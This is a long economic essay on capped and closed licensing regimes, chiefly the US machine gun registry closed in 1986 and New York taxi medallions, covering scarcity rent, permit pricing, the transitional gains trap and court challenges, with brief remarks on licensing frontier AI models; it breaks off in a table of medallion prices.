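# What closed registries did to regulated technologies, and what that implies for licensing frontier AI models

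## What a closed registry is and how a cap turns a permit into an asset

A license is official permission to make, own or operate something. Most licensing has no numerical limit. A state that licenses nurses or pharmacies sets a standard and gives permission to every applicant who meets it. Under a capped license regime, the government also fixes how many permissions exist, or how much the holders may make, and does not raise the limit with demand. An applicant can then meet every requirement and still be refused. Economists have long studied the effects of such caps, which bear on current proposals to license frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

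The two kinds of licensing can be used together. New York limited the number of taxis far more tightly than the number of licensed drivers. In 2015 more than 50,000 licensed drivers competed to lease about 13,400 medallions, the metal plaques required to operate a cab. These figures come from Snead (2015), *Taxicab Medallion Systems*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that opposes such caps.

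### What a cap can limit

A cap can fall on items, on holders, on yearly output or on an input, and that choice decides what can still grow.

A closed registry is the strictest form of cap, in which whatever was on the list at the cut-off date stays legal and nobody may add to it. US law applies one to privately owned machine guns. Private people may own or transfer a machine gun only if somebody lawfully possessed that particular gun before May 19, 1986. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer and possession of machine guns* lets the registered owner keep such a gun or transfer it to a buyer who meets the federal requirements. Manufacturers may still make new machine guns for government agencies, for export and as samples for dealers who supply governments, so the list is closed only to private owners. Among the best-documented capped regimes (US machine guns, New York taxis, US controlled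 medicines, ozone-depleting chemicals and Singapore cars), only the machine gun registry is closed in this strict sense.

US drug quotas, by contrast, cap yearly output, and the government resets them every year. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General estimates how much of each tightly controlled substance the country will need for medicine, research, industry, export and reserves, and divides that total among registered manufacturers. A registered company that did not make the substance the year before can apply for a share, and any quota holder can ask for more partway through the year. In practice, the Drug Enforcement Administration sets the quotas. Its 2026 quotas took effect on January 5, and its head may adjust them during the year (DEA, 2026).

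A cap on holders limits how many firms may operate but leaves each of them free to expand. The cap need not be a written number. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades while the freight they hauled grew immensely, and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year.

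Stigler also described a cap on an input. The US oil import quotas of 1959 limited how much foreign crude refiners could bring in and gave each refiner a share. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest 3.8 percent. A refiner could still grow by buying domestic oil at a higher price.

A permit's value under these caps depends on whether it limits output or only entry. Barichello (1984), in *Analyzing an Agricultural Marketing Quota*, pointed out that a farmer who buys a little more output quota pays only for the profit on the extra output. Someone who buys an entry license with no limit on output pays for the whole profit of being in the industry, so the license gains value whenever its holder finds a way to sell more.

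### Scarcity rent and the price of a permit

Scarcity rent is the extra income a permit holder earns only because others cannot enter. It is unusually easy to measure in the Canadian milk market. Farmers may sell only as much milk as their quota covers, and in Alberta they can buy quota or, in effect, rent it for a time. In 2022 Alberta farmers received about 92 Canadian cents a liter, and quota rented for about 26 cents a liter, according to Barichello (2022), in *Pulling Back the Veil*. A farmer who pays 26 cents for the right to sell a liter must expect to produce it for about 65 cents, so the 26 cents is scarcity rent. That November, buying enough quota to cover one average cow's milk cost about C$44,000.

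The purchase price follows from the yearly rent. Let r be the rent that a permit brings in each year, i the interest rate the buyer could earn elsewhere, and d the chance in any year that the protection ends, whether because the government lifts the cap or because competition arrives from outside it. A buyer who pays V collects r each year and loses, on average, d × V to the risk that the permit becomes worthless. Buyers bid the price up until the remainder equals ordinary interest, r − dV = iV, which rearranges to

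V = r / (i + d)

Take an invented permit that brings in $60,000 a year when the interest rate is 5 percent.

| Yearly chance that the protection ends (d) | Price of the permit (V) | Rent as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000,000 | 6% |
| 5% | $600,000 | 10% |
| 20% | $240,000 | 25% |

The holder's income is $60,000 in every row. If buyers raise their estimate of the chance of abolition from 1 percent to 20 percent, the permit loses about three quarters of its value before any rule has changed.

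Barichello uses a fuller version, which in the same notation is V = r(1 − d) / (i + d − g). Here g is the yearly growth that buyers expect, and the term (1 − d) allows for the protection ending before the year's rent comes in. With d at 5 percent and growth at 2 percent, the invented permit is worth $712,500 instead of $600,000. In Alberta, growth over the decade to 2021 came from both the price of quota, which rose by about 2.9 percent a year, and existing holders' allotments, which grew by about 2.6 percent a year. A cap that expands with demand can thus leave permits as expensive as before, as long as the expansion goes to incumbents, the firms and people who already hold permits.

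Quota markets suggest that d can be large. Sumner and Wilson (2005), in *Capitalization of Farm Policy Benefits and the Rate of Return*, found that California dairy quota returned about 27 percent a year, far more than typical financial assets, although it added little or no risk to a farmer's portfolio. They thought it plausible that owners feared a change in policy. If all of that return were rent and the interest rate were 5 percent, the simple formula would put d at 22 percent. For Canadian milk quota, Barichello put d at about 20 percent in the 1980s, 15 percent on average from 1998 to 2009, and 3 percent in Alberta in 2022. The 3 percent figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the growth rate he assumes, and his own formula gives 7 or 8 percent with the prices and rates he lists. On either figure, farmers had become much more confident that the quota would last.

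### The terms of the permit

The way a government hands out permits determines who collects the rent. It can give them free to firms already in the market when the rule begins (grandfathering) or auction them. An auction sends the money to the treasury instead of to incumbents, but buyers of the product gain nothing directly, because the price they pay depends on how much the cap lets through. Stigler made the same point about oil, where a tariff would have kept "the profits of exclusion" for the public, while free import quotas gave them to refiners. Fullerton and Metcalf (2001), in *Environmental Controls, Scarcity Rents, and Pre-Existing Distortions*, compared ways of reducing pollution and found a further economic loss when scarcity rents stay in private hands. Those rents raise prices and so cut the real value of wages, which income taxes have already reduced. A tax that raises revenue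 can protect the environment equally well without this effect.

A permit that holders may sell has a visible price, but even one they may not sell has franchise value, the amount a holder would lose if the government revoked it. If the holder is a company, its share price includes that value. Economists usually favor trade because it moves permits to whoever can use them most profitably, but *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed allotments can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are poor substitutes for one another. For example, if two towns both need clean air, a trade that moves all the pollution into one of them leaves the total unchanged and may increase the harm.

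Permits can also expire. With no risk of early abolition, the invented permit above would sell for $1.2 million if it had no end date, but for about $463,000 if it lasted ten years. The ten-year permit would be worth nothing on its last day. Singapore auctions car permits that expire, so the government can reduce the number of cars without taking permits from holders who expected to keep them.

Every exempt use also needs its own policing. Under the machine gun rules, for example, a dealer who closes down must transfer any gun made after the cut-off to a government body or to another qualified dealer or manufacturer, because otherwise the exempt guns would end up in private hands.

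### The transitional gains trap

In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the American economist Gordon Tullock tried to explain why so many programs that appear to help an industry leave the people in it no richer than anyone else. He argued that the gain arrives once, when the program begins, and that the price of entry then absorbs it. His main illustration was the taxi medallion, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*.

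Suppose the government gives the invented permit free to a firm already in business, at a time when buyers put d at 1 percent. That firm is $1,000,000 richer on the day the cap takes effect. Some years later it sells the permit to a newcomer, who borrows the whole price at 5 percent. The newcomer collects $60,000 a year and pays $50,000 in interest. The remaining $10,000 only compensates for the 1 percent yearly chance of losing a million dollars, so the newcomer earns an ordinary return. Customers are still paying the higher price, but the first holder took the gain out of the industry when it sold the permit. If the government now lifts the cap, the newcomer loses the permit's entire value and still owes the loan.

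Holders therefore fight to keep a privilege that earns them only ordinary returns, and abolishing the cap seems unfair even to people who think it was a mistake. In *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (1986), Tullock added that lobbying costs tend to use up the original gain too, so little of what customers pay brings anyone a lasting benefit.

Sources disagree about how hard the trap is to escape. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, wrote that the harm done by restrictive licensing is usually irreversible. Van Kooten (2019) was more hopeful about Canadian milk, calculating that compensating dairy farmers at the market value of their quota would cost $5.9 billion, or $2.9 billion if the payments were targeted, while their economic loss from abolition would be between $0.2 billion and $1.9 billion. Van Kooten concluded that costs of this size need not block reform. A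 government that pays the quoted price of every permit will overpay, partly because some holders never paid that price.

### Why governments cap anyway

One explanation for closed registries is that industries ask for them. Stigler's central claim was that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He asked why oil refiners had sought import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. He answered that they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner it attracted, whereas a quota keeps newcomers out. Tullock reasoned similarly about Alaska's oil money. Cash payments to residents would draw migrants until the advantage vanished, unless the state gave out a fixed number of certificates at the start. Some readers find Stigler's rule too sweeping. A reply that ProMarket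 published for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article argued that regulators' own beliefs about good consequences matter in almost every case.

A cap can also be the better tool on its merits. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, compared two ways of controlling an activity, setting a price for it and fixing its quantity. A regulator who knew every cost could get the same result either way. A regulator who guesses wrong about costs gets an unexpected quantity after setting a price, and an unexpected cost after fixing a quantity. Weitzman measured the advantage of the price as

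Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where σ² is the size of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ (positive) is how sharply marginal cost rises with quantity, and B″ (negative) is how sharply marginal benefit falls. Fixing the quantity wins when benefits curve more than costs, which happens near a threshold where a small miss does great damage. His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights: offering a price per flight would be the efficient way to find planes, but too few would mean disaster. The case for prices grows when there are many independent producers with different costs, because a price leaves the work to the cheapest of them.

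A cap also has administrative benefits, since a regulator can inspect twenty firms more closely than two hundred, and a firm with a valuable license has more to lose by breaking the rules. Snead accepts that inspecting fewer taxis costs less but objects that this leaves out what riders pay as a result. He adds that cities enforce insurance and driver standards without any cap. To reduce congestion, he would charge directly for road use. His argument is strong where each unit does a small, measurable amount of harm, but weaker where the danger comes from the total or nobody can put a price on the harm beforehand.

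Weitzman noted that the case for fixing the quantity disappears if users can buy any amount from outside at a fixed price, because the benefit curve becomes a straight line. This matters for every capped product. The licensed total then no longer determines how much people use, since unlicensed supply makes up the difference. Unlicensed supply means whatever reaches users from outside the cap, whether illegal, foreign or a legal substitute.

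## Machine guns in the United States: the registry closed in 1986

The American machine gun registry is the simplest of these caps to study. Since May 1986, the number of machine guns that private individuals may own has been able to fall but not rise. Researchers can compare forty years of prices, crimes and lawsuits with what economists predict about caps.

### From a tax to a closed list

Congress first controlled machine guns through the National Firearms Act of June 26, 1934, which also covered silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and similar weapons that criminals had often used during Prohibition. The Act set up a federal registry and imposed a $200 tax each time someone made or transferred one of these weapons. That was worth more than $4,000 in today's money, but Congress never raised the tax, and by the 1980s inflation had made it a nuisance rather than a prohibitive expense.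 It still deterred people from buying the cheapest guns. Many buyers would not pay "a $200 tax on a $125 Sten", a crude British submachine gun, as Frank Iannamico recalled in 2017 in Small Arms Review, a magazine for collectors.

The Gun Control Act of 1968 closed part of the registry. It gave people who held unregistered weapons until December 1 of that year to register them without penalty. After that date an unregistered weapon was contraband, and its holder could only surrender or forfeit it, as the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General explains in *National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record* (2007). Iannamico writes that some owners never heard of the amnesty and others distrusted the government. Those who registered often had guns they had brought home from the Second World War, Korea or Vietnam, and some of these guns now draw bids in the middle five figures.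 The United States also stopped importing complete machine guns for private buyers in 1968, but licensed manufacturers could still build and register new ones, so the legal supply could grow.

The Firearms Owners' Protection Act ended that growth on May 19, 1986. A late amendment, now section 922(o) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, barred private owners from registering new machine guns and made it a crime for them to possess one made after that date. Government agencies, including local police, are exempt.

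Manufacturers had less than six weeks' warning, since the House of Representatives had adopted the amendment on April 10. Many worked overtime to make and register guns before the deadline, according to Iannamico, and the price of a transferable gun, one that private people may buy and sell, doubled overnight. Manufacturers also registered loose parts, because federal regulators had earlier decided that certain small parts that convert a semi-automatic rifle to automatic fire counted as machine guns and were illegal unless registered. Iannamico says this decision backfired because manufacturers responded by registering all kinds of parts, each of which became a permanent entry on the list.

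### A shrinking list with errors in it

It is unclear how many guns were registered before the closure. Brown's 2010 article *182,619* cites an estimate of about 250,000 for that day. Its title is the number of transferable guns that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which runs the registry, counted in a November 2007 audit. By February 24, 2016 the number was 175,977, according to government figures obtained by a collectors' association and published by The Truth About Guns, a pro-gun website. The stock shrank by about 800 guns a year between the two counts, or roughly 0.4 percent. To fall from 250,000 to 182,619, it would have had to lose more than 3,000 a year over the two decades before the audit, so the estimate for 1986 is probably too high.

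Guns leave the registry when police confiscate them or heirs give them up, and nobody can replace them. Brown tells of a widow who asked ATF to collect and destroy her late husband's nearly 100 guns.

The exempt stock, by contrast, appears to have grown. In 2016 the registry held 297,667 machine guns in the restricted category, mostly post-1986 guns for governments and their suppliers, and 17,020 older dealer samples. By June 2025 it held about 2,382,403 machine guns of all kinds, according to a figure one judge quoted in the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2026). The law forbids additions to the transferable list, so the increase must come from guns that ordinary buyers cannot own, or from a change in how ATF counts.

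Accurate records also matter far more in a closed registry than in an open one. If a clerk loses the entry for an ordinary licensed product, the owner can apply again, but the owner of a machine gun missing from the registry cannot, because it accepts no new entries. By 2007 citizens had complained to Congress that errors in the registry exposed innocent owners to prosecution, and the inspector general investigated.

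The registry's records were poor. The inspector general's office surveyed 299 ATF investigators who inspect gun dealers, and 139 (46.5 percent) said they found a mismatch between the registry and the dealer's stock "always" or "most of the time". When asked who was at fault, 133 said the error was in the registry always or most of the time, and only six said the dealer was usually to blame. The software could create two records for one weapon, list the wrong owner, or leave older entries out of a search because a field was blank. Staff had no usable manual and entered data inconsistently. In March 2007 ATF had a backlog of 61 discrepancy reports, and an error could go uncorrected for three years, until the dealer's next inspection.

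However, the inspector general found no case in which an error had led to a wrongful seizure or prosecution. The office asked the collectors' association for examples and received none. Investigators referred few cases to criminal agents, and between 2000 and 2006 prosecutors charged only 15 licensed dealers with violating the National Firearms Act alone. It also helped that owners must keep their approved application form, which can prove registration when the database is wrong. The findings do cast doubt on the exact counts of transferable guns, because duplicate records would inflate them and missing records would reduce them. The association's director warned of a margin of error when releasing the 2016 figures.

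### What happened to prices

No exchange quotes machine gun prices. The record consists of advertisements, auction results and the recollections of dealers and collectors, most of whom own the guns and have reason to want high prices. The longest price record for a single model is for the M16A1, a military rifle made by Colt. In a later article, from about 2022, Iannamico reported a price of $500 in 1984 and an average of $2,100 in a magazine's 1992 advertisements. He gave only comparisons for recent prices, but they suggest the gun sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

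| Year | Price of an M16A1 | In 2022 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $500 | about $1,400 |
| 1992 | $2,100 | about $4,400 |
| 2017 | Comparable to a new car | Tens of thousands |
| About 2022 | Comparable to an average house in 1980 | Tens of thousands |

After inflation, the price roughly tripled between 1984 and 1992. Most of that increase came from the doubling when the registry closed, and Iannamico describes the increases that followed as modest. If the rifle cost between $20,000 and $40,000 in 2022, its price had risen 5 to 8 percent a year above inflation for three decades.

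Prices rose unevenly. After the American housing slump, a writer in Small Arms Review reported that machine guns had become cheaper than five years before, as buyers saved their cash. Fortune (2018) reported that some had doubled in value over ten years. Capitol Armory's *Understanding Transferable Machine Guns*, a dealer's guide, claims that prices rarely drop and at worst stay flat for short periods, but the reported fall after the slump contradicts this. The guide prices an Uzi submachine gun at $14,000 or more, up from under $10,000 a few years earlier. Before 1986, a converted Uzi retailed for about $700.

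Iannamico attributes these prices more to the internet than to the closure. In 1965 the country had three dealers in such guns, and for decades afterwards buyers searched the classified pages of Shotgun News and telephoned the sellers. Many Americans believed private ownership was illegal. Once owners could discuss the law and show their guns online, far more people learned that they could buy one.

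This explanation fits the slow growth of the late 1980s and early 1990s better than the closure alone does, because a fixed supply does not raise prices year after year unless demand keeps growing. But the internet cannot explain why prices doubled overnight in 1986, and it cannot explain by itself why extra demand led to higher prices instead of more guns. In the early 1980s a Colt AR-15, the semi-automatic civilian counterpart of the M16, retailed for about $400, and automatic fire added only about $100 to the price, plus the tax. The internet widened the market for both rifles. When demand for the AR-15 grew, new manufacturers produced many copies, and an ordinary one still costs around $1,000 or less. The M16 costs tens of thousands because manufacturers may not add to the civilian supply, so the extra demand became scarcity rent for people who already owned the guns.

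Curtis Earl, the best-known machine gun dealer of the time, published a chart claiming that his prices had risen 2,080 percent between 1965 and 1979, or 149 percent a year. The yearly figure is the total divided by fourteen. Compounded, the increase was about 25 percent a year, still faster than any after the closure. The chart deserves little weight because Earl printed it on the back of his catalog to sell guns, under a heading that called them the buyer's best investment. If it is even roughly right, the increase may reflect the 1968 import ban, which had already fixed the supply of original foreign guns, while newly built guns stayed cheap until 1986.

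### What buyers pay for

The price of a registered machine gun covers both the gun and the legal right to own it. Closing the registry raised the value of that right, so the cheapest guns gained most in proportion. Small submachine guns known as MAC-10s and MAC-11s sold new for under $200 in the 1980s and now sell for low five-figure sums. Capitol Armory puts the starting price for any transferable machine gun at about $7,000. Few of the cheapest guns would sell for more than a few hundred dollars if factories could make them again, so most of the $7,000 pays for the registration.

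An auction came close to isolating that price. In September 2011, Rock Island Auction Company sold a registered metal tube, the unfinished body of a Sten gun, for $3,163. The company remarked that without the tax stamp, the tube would have brought ten years in prison instead of money.

At the minimum price of $7,000 each, the 175,977 guns that were transferable in 2016 would be worth about $1.2 billion, and the true total is higher because many cost several times that. Owners would lose most of that value if Congress or a court reopened the registry. This is the transitional gains trap that Tullock described, with the losses falling on collectors who paid the full price. Yet the organized owners have not simply defended the closure. Brown urged readers to join the collectors' association to protect their investment, but he also hoped for another amnesty, which would add guns to the registry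 and push prices down.

Demand has shifted toward whichever registered items are most useful. In the 1980s advertisers sold conversion parts for AR-type rifles for as little as $29, and few people registered one because the tax was seven times the price. Most owners who wanted a legal automatic rifle registered the rifle's body instead. Registered parts have since matched, and often exceeded, the price of a complete Colt M16A1. Each is registered as one machine gun, but Iannamico attributes the part's price to its versatility, since the owner can move it between any number of rifles, including models designed decades after 1986, while a registered body remains one rifle.

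Owners also improve the guns they have. The law fixes which registered items may exist but lets owners replace much of the rest of the gun. Lage Manufacturing sells new upper sections that make old MAC-type guns fire more slowly and handle more easily, and a later version lets them fire rifle ammunition. Iannamico credits the company with most of the rise in the price of those guns. A closed registry can therefore hold the number of items steady while their performance rises, and the same problem would arise if the holder of a license for an AI model updated the model.

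Higher prices have changed how people use the guns. Poling (2015) wrote that the market had split into collectors and shooters, who used to be the same people. In 1965 the owner of an original German submachine gun had little money in it and would happily take it to a range in the rain. Current prices give owners a reason to keep such a gun out of the rain. They also give owners a reason to sell, and Iannamico notes that nobody with a $500 rifle had much reason to do so.

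### Crime and guns outside the registry

Gun-rights writers often say that registered machine guns are almost never used in crimes. The Truth About Guns says "virtually never" but gives no count or source. The inspector general found few prosecutions, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because that figure covers dealers and not robberies or killings. The claim is still plausible because an owner has passed a federal application, has a serial number on file and holds an asset worth thousands of dollars, which makes the gun a poor choice for a crime.

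Even if the claim is true, it is little evidence of what the 1986 closure achieved, because owners already had to register their guns and pay the tax before then. To credit the closure with the low crime rate, one would have to show that registered guns were a problem while the registry was open, or would have become one had it stayed open.

Courts sometimes describe machine guns as used mainly for crime, as the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit did in *United States v. Berger* (2026). That description applies to guns outside the registry, which criminals most often get by converting an ordinary pistol or rifle with a small device. The law treats the device itself as a machine gun, and nobody has been able to register a new one for private ownership since 1986.

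Recoveries of these devices have risen steeply. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, published in volumes between 2022 and 2025, reported 814 devices for 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 for 2017 to 2021. A later volume reported 658 in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023, more than in all of 2017 to 2021. These figures count what police found, recognized and passed on. Some of the rise may have come from officers learning what to look for, but a ninefold increase in four years is too large for that to explain all of it.

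Easier supply is a likelier cause of the surge than the registry's closure. Sellers abroad began to ship illegal conversion devices by mail, and 3D printers let people produce them at home. The closure did raise the price of the cheapest legal machine gun to thousands of dollars while conversion devices remained cheap, but it happened about thirty years before the surge, so something more recent must have set the surge off.

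Before 1986, the open registry, with its high fixed tax, had also failed to bring the cheapest devices into the legal market, which weakens the case against closing it. People could buy conversion parts for $10 to $29 and make them legal by registering them and paying the $200 tax. Hardly any buyers registered them, even though using an unregistered part was already a felony.

Silencers offer a second test, because the 1934 law covers them too and Congress never closed their registry. Until 2026, anyone eligible could buy one by registering it and paying $200. ATF's annual count of registered silencers grew from about 285,000 in 2011 to about 2.7 million in 2021, while the stock of transferable machine guns slowly fell. If a closed registry were the main reason people break the law, illegal silencers should be rare.

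Unregistered silencers sometimes turn up beside illegal machine guns. Federal agents intercepted three silencers on their way from China to the Pennsylvania home of Joseph Berger, a decorated Navy veteran. In the house they found a dozen silencers and more than five dozen guns, thirteen of them fully automatic. Berger could not have registered the machine guns. He could have bought silencers legally, but his were unregistered. The case shows that the same kind of foreign seller can serve buyers whether a registry is open or closed. One household is too little evidence to establish the effect of closing a registry, and a proper test would compare yearly recoveries of unregistered silencers with those of conversion devices over the same period.

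The closure probably adds some illegal demand from enthusiasts who would register if they could. It can have little effect on people the law bars from owning any gun. Daniel Kittson, for example, already had a felony conviction when he sold a Soviet-era machine gun to an undercover agent (Bloomberg Government, *Ninth Circuit Upholds Federal Machine Gun Ban in Split Decision*, 2025), so an open registry would not have accepted him.

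The exemption for police created a different problem, diversion, in which legally made products move into illegal use. In *United States v. Wendt*, a federal jury in Iowa in 2024 convicted Bradley Wendt, the police chief of the small town of Adair, who also owned a gun store. He had lied to ATF to obtain machine guns, claiming that his department wanted them for its own use or for a demonstration. A police chief's signature is valuable because the closure denies the same guns to everyone else, and ATF must rely on thousands of local departments to sign honestly.

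### The registry in court

Challengers argue that section 922(o) violates the Second Amendment, which protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. They also argue that Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce does not allow it to ban the mere possession of a gun. Neither argument has yet reopened the registry, although judges came close to reconsidering both in 2026.

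Jamaion Wilson, convicted in Texas of possessing a machine gun, raised a Second Amendment challenge. In January a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against him because the court's 2016 precedent bound it. On April 30 the court voted 10 to 7 against rehearing the case as a full court. Judge Don Willett voted with the majority but called the court's precedents on both the Second Amendment and Congress's power dubious. He thought Wilson's case was the wrong one for revisiting them, partly because Wilson had never argued that Congress lacked the power to pass the ban. The law also covers huge guns mounted on aircraft, so a challenge to every application of it would probably fail. Judge James Ho, who dissented, counted nine of the seventeen judges as acknowledging difficulties with the precedent.

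The disagreement is partly about what counts as a common weapon. Willett found it hard to see how millions of registered machine guns could be unusual, but at most about 176,000 of those are available to private buyers, and the rest belong to the exempt stock. The government's argument is circular if a court treats the small number in private hands as proof that the guns are unusual, because the ban on new guns keeps that number small. When the Third Circuit upheld the ban in *Berger* on September 1, it avoided some of this difficulty by also examining the weapon's features. It concluded that automatic fire is too inaccurate for self-defense, citing Army training guidance.

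A Texas gun club and three of its members, who wanted to convert their own rifles lawfully, brought the commerce argument back to the Fifth Circuit. In their March complaint, they conceded that a 1997 precedent blocked their claim (*Temple Gun Club v Bondi Complaint*, published by the Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2026). They asked the full court to hear the case at once so that it could overturn that precedent. The judges refused by 9 to 8 on November 4 (*Temple Gun Club v. Blanche*, Fifth Circuit, 2026). Willett voted for the hearing this time, while three judges who had wanted to rehear Wilson's case voted against it. The court has meanwhile agreed to reconsider how it applies the commerce power to the federal ban on gun possession by felons, and its ruling could also decide the machine gun question.

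Wilson petitioned the Supreme Court on July 29. His petition, *Wilson v. United States* (2026), linked his case to two cases about bans on AR-15s, because lower courts had held that the AR-15 is indistinguishable from the M16 for Second Amendment purposes. The Supreme Court scheduled argument in those two cases for December 2. It also listed two challenges to the National Firearms Act's registration rules for the justices' private conference on December 11, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 11/30/2026* (2026).

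A ruling in Texas has already loosened the rules for silencers. In 2025 Congress cut the $200 tax on silencers and short-barreled guns to zero but kept the registration requirement. On August 5, 2026, Judge James Wesley Hendrix held that Congress had based registration on its power to tax, so the requirement had no constitutional basis without a tax. His order covers only the plaintiffs, who include Texas and 14 other states, and it took effect on August 13 after the Justice Department declined to seek an emergency appeal (Nguyen, 2026, *Limits on certain firearms, silencers lifted for now in Texas*). Machine guns stayed under the old rules because Congress kept their $200 tax (Halbrook, 2026, *$0 Tax Left NFA with No Constitutional Basis*). Even if Congress abolished that tax, the list of transferable machine guns would stay closed, because section 922(o) separately bans new ones. That ban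 rests on the power over commerce, which the Temple Gun Club disputes.

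## Taxis in New York: medallions and the 2018 freeze on app-based car licenses

Transferable machine guns have held their value for forty years. New York's taxi medallions held theirs for longer, until app-based cars, which operated under a different license, began to compete with taxis. A medallion now sells for about a tenth of its peak price. In 2018 the city capped the number of app-based car licenses too.

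### What a medallion permits

At least 16,900 taxis worked in New York in the 1930s. In 1937 the city's aldermen decided that a surplus of taxis was holding down drivers' earnings and clogging the streets. They responded with the Haas Act, which let existing license holders keep their licenses for an annual fee and limited the total to 13,595. This history comes from the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a group of council members, owners, drivers, lenders and academics that the city convened during the later debt crisis.

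At first the cap had little effect. Owners let licenses lapse, and by the 1940s only 11,787 remained, which suggests that many owners thought a medallion was not worth its renewal fee. The number stayed there for half a century. The Act allowed the city to issue more medallions with the council's approval, but Mayor Ed Koch tried to do so in 1985 and failed. The city began to auction new ones in 1996 and had sold 1,850 by 2014. There are now 13,587, eight fewer than the 1937 limit.

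A medallion entitles its owner to pick up passengers who hail a cab on the street, anywhere in the five boroughs. The owner may sell it to any buyer the city approves, or lease it to other drivers. The Haas Act reserved part of the supply for small owners. In 2011 and 2012, about 40 percent of medallions belonged to individuals who had to drive at least 210 shifts a year, according to *Frictions in a Competitive, Regulated Market* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Salz, 2018). About 70 fleet companies managed the rest and rented cabs to drivers by the shift or the week. The rule prevented a few companies from owning all the medallions, but it also meant that thousands of drivers would put their savings into a single asset.

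In the 1960s medallion cabs began to carry radios and take trips booked by telephone, and drivers often refused people on the street, in some cases because of their race or neighborhood. By 1987 the Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city's regulator since 1971, had ordered the radios removed and limited medallion cabs to street hails. Only other businesses, such as neighborhood car services and black limousine services, could take booked rides. Their cars needed a for-hire vehicle license, which the city gave to every applicant who qualified. The value of a medallion therefore depended on hailing a cab being much more convenient than booking a car.

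### Passengers under the cap

Medallion cabs had to serve the whole city, but most stayed in midtown and lower Manhattan and at the two airports. Elsewhere people relied on neighborhood car services, whose drivers also picked up passengers on the street, though their licenses did not allow it. Other drivers had no license at all. These unauthorized pickups lasted for decades because they served places that medallion cabs neglected.

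In 2013 the city tried to legalize some of this trade by creating green cabs, which could take street hails only outside the busiest part of Manhattan. The apps soon took many of their customers. In 2023 the commission offered unused green-cab licenses for cars that would take only booked trips, and issued 3,509 permits. By February 2026 only 441 of them were in good standing, according to the Staten Islander (2026).

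Fréchette and his colleagues tried to measure what the cap cost passengers. They had a record of every yellow cab trip in 2011 and 2012, including the fare, the distance and where the trip began and ended. The record did not show how many people were waiting for a cab, so they estimated it. They simulated cabs and passengers moving around the city to learn how the number of pickups depends on the number of empty cabs, the number of people waiting and the speed of traffic. Since they knew the number of pickups, the number of empty cabs and the speed, they could solve for the number of people waiting.

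They then built a model in which drivers choose each day whether to start a shift and each hour whether to stop, and passengers are less likely to take a cab if the wait is long. The city sets fares, so prices cannot rise at rush hour to reduce demand, and longer waits reduce it instead.

The data showed that cabs were scarce and often empty. Depending on the hour, working cabs had no passenger 30 to 70 percent of the time, and drivers spent 5 to 16 minutes looking for their next fare. The average trip lasted 12 minutes. The researchers used the model to estimate what would happen if the city changed one thing at a time.

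| Change | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| 10 percent more medallions | 9.4 percent more cabs working |
| Same medallions, one dispatcher for all cabs | Almost as many more cabs working, and 11 percent more trips |
| Same number of cabs, half dispatched and half hailed | Worse overall than hailing alone |

The first result falls slightly short of 10 percent because more competition lowers earnings, so drivers work shorter shifts. The effect is small because shorter waits also attract more passengers. In the second case, drivers and passengers find each other faster, so driving pays better and more of the existing cabs go out. The third fails because splitting the market leaves each half with fewer cabs near any given passenger.

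These are simulations of one city before the apps had grown large, but they weaken the idea that the number of permits alone determined how much service New Yorkers got. A better way of matching cabs to passengers would have improved service as much as 1,300 extra medallions. The commission had moved away from better matching in 1987, when it banned the radios. The third result does not show that Uber made passengers worse off, because the simulation kept the number of cabs fixed, while Uber added tens of thousands of cars.

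### A million-dollar permit

Jon Gray, the president of the investment firm Blackstone, calculated that medallions gained roughly 10 percent a year in value for 66 years, not counting income from them. He offered the figure as a warning about disruption (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*).

No single series covers the whole rise and fall of medallion prices. The City of New York's *June 2013 Medallion Sales Chart* (2013) and *June 2014 Medallion Sales Chart* (2014) list individual sales. The best figures for the city's own auctions are the highest bids, reported in ABC11's *2 New York City taxi medallions fetch $2.5 million at auction*. An article circulated by UTRC, a university transportation research center, covers a later sale by a credit union. Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation* gives monthly averages for 2021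 and 2022. The yearly averages come from *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual report of Marblegate Capital Corporation, the largest medallion owner. The latest price comes from Nessen and Khalifeh's *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (2026).

| Date | Price of one medallion | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About $650,000 | Half the highest bid for a pair at a city auction |
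| June 2013 | $1,015,000 to $1,100,000 | Sales of unrestricted individual medallions |
| Late 2013 | $1,250,000 | Half the highest bid for a pair at a city auction |
| June 2014 | $970,000 to $1,050,000 | Sales of unrestricted individual medallions |
| Early 2018 | $185,000 | Six medallions sold together by a credit union |
| May 2021 | $79,106 | Monthly average |
| May 2022 | $137,330 | Monthly average |
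| 2024 | $104,423 | Yearly average, without foreclosures |
| 2025 | $106,860 | Yearly average, without foreclosures |
| October 2026 | Around $100,000 | Recent sales in city records |

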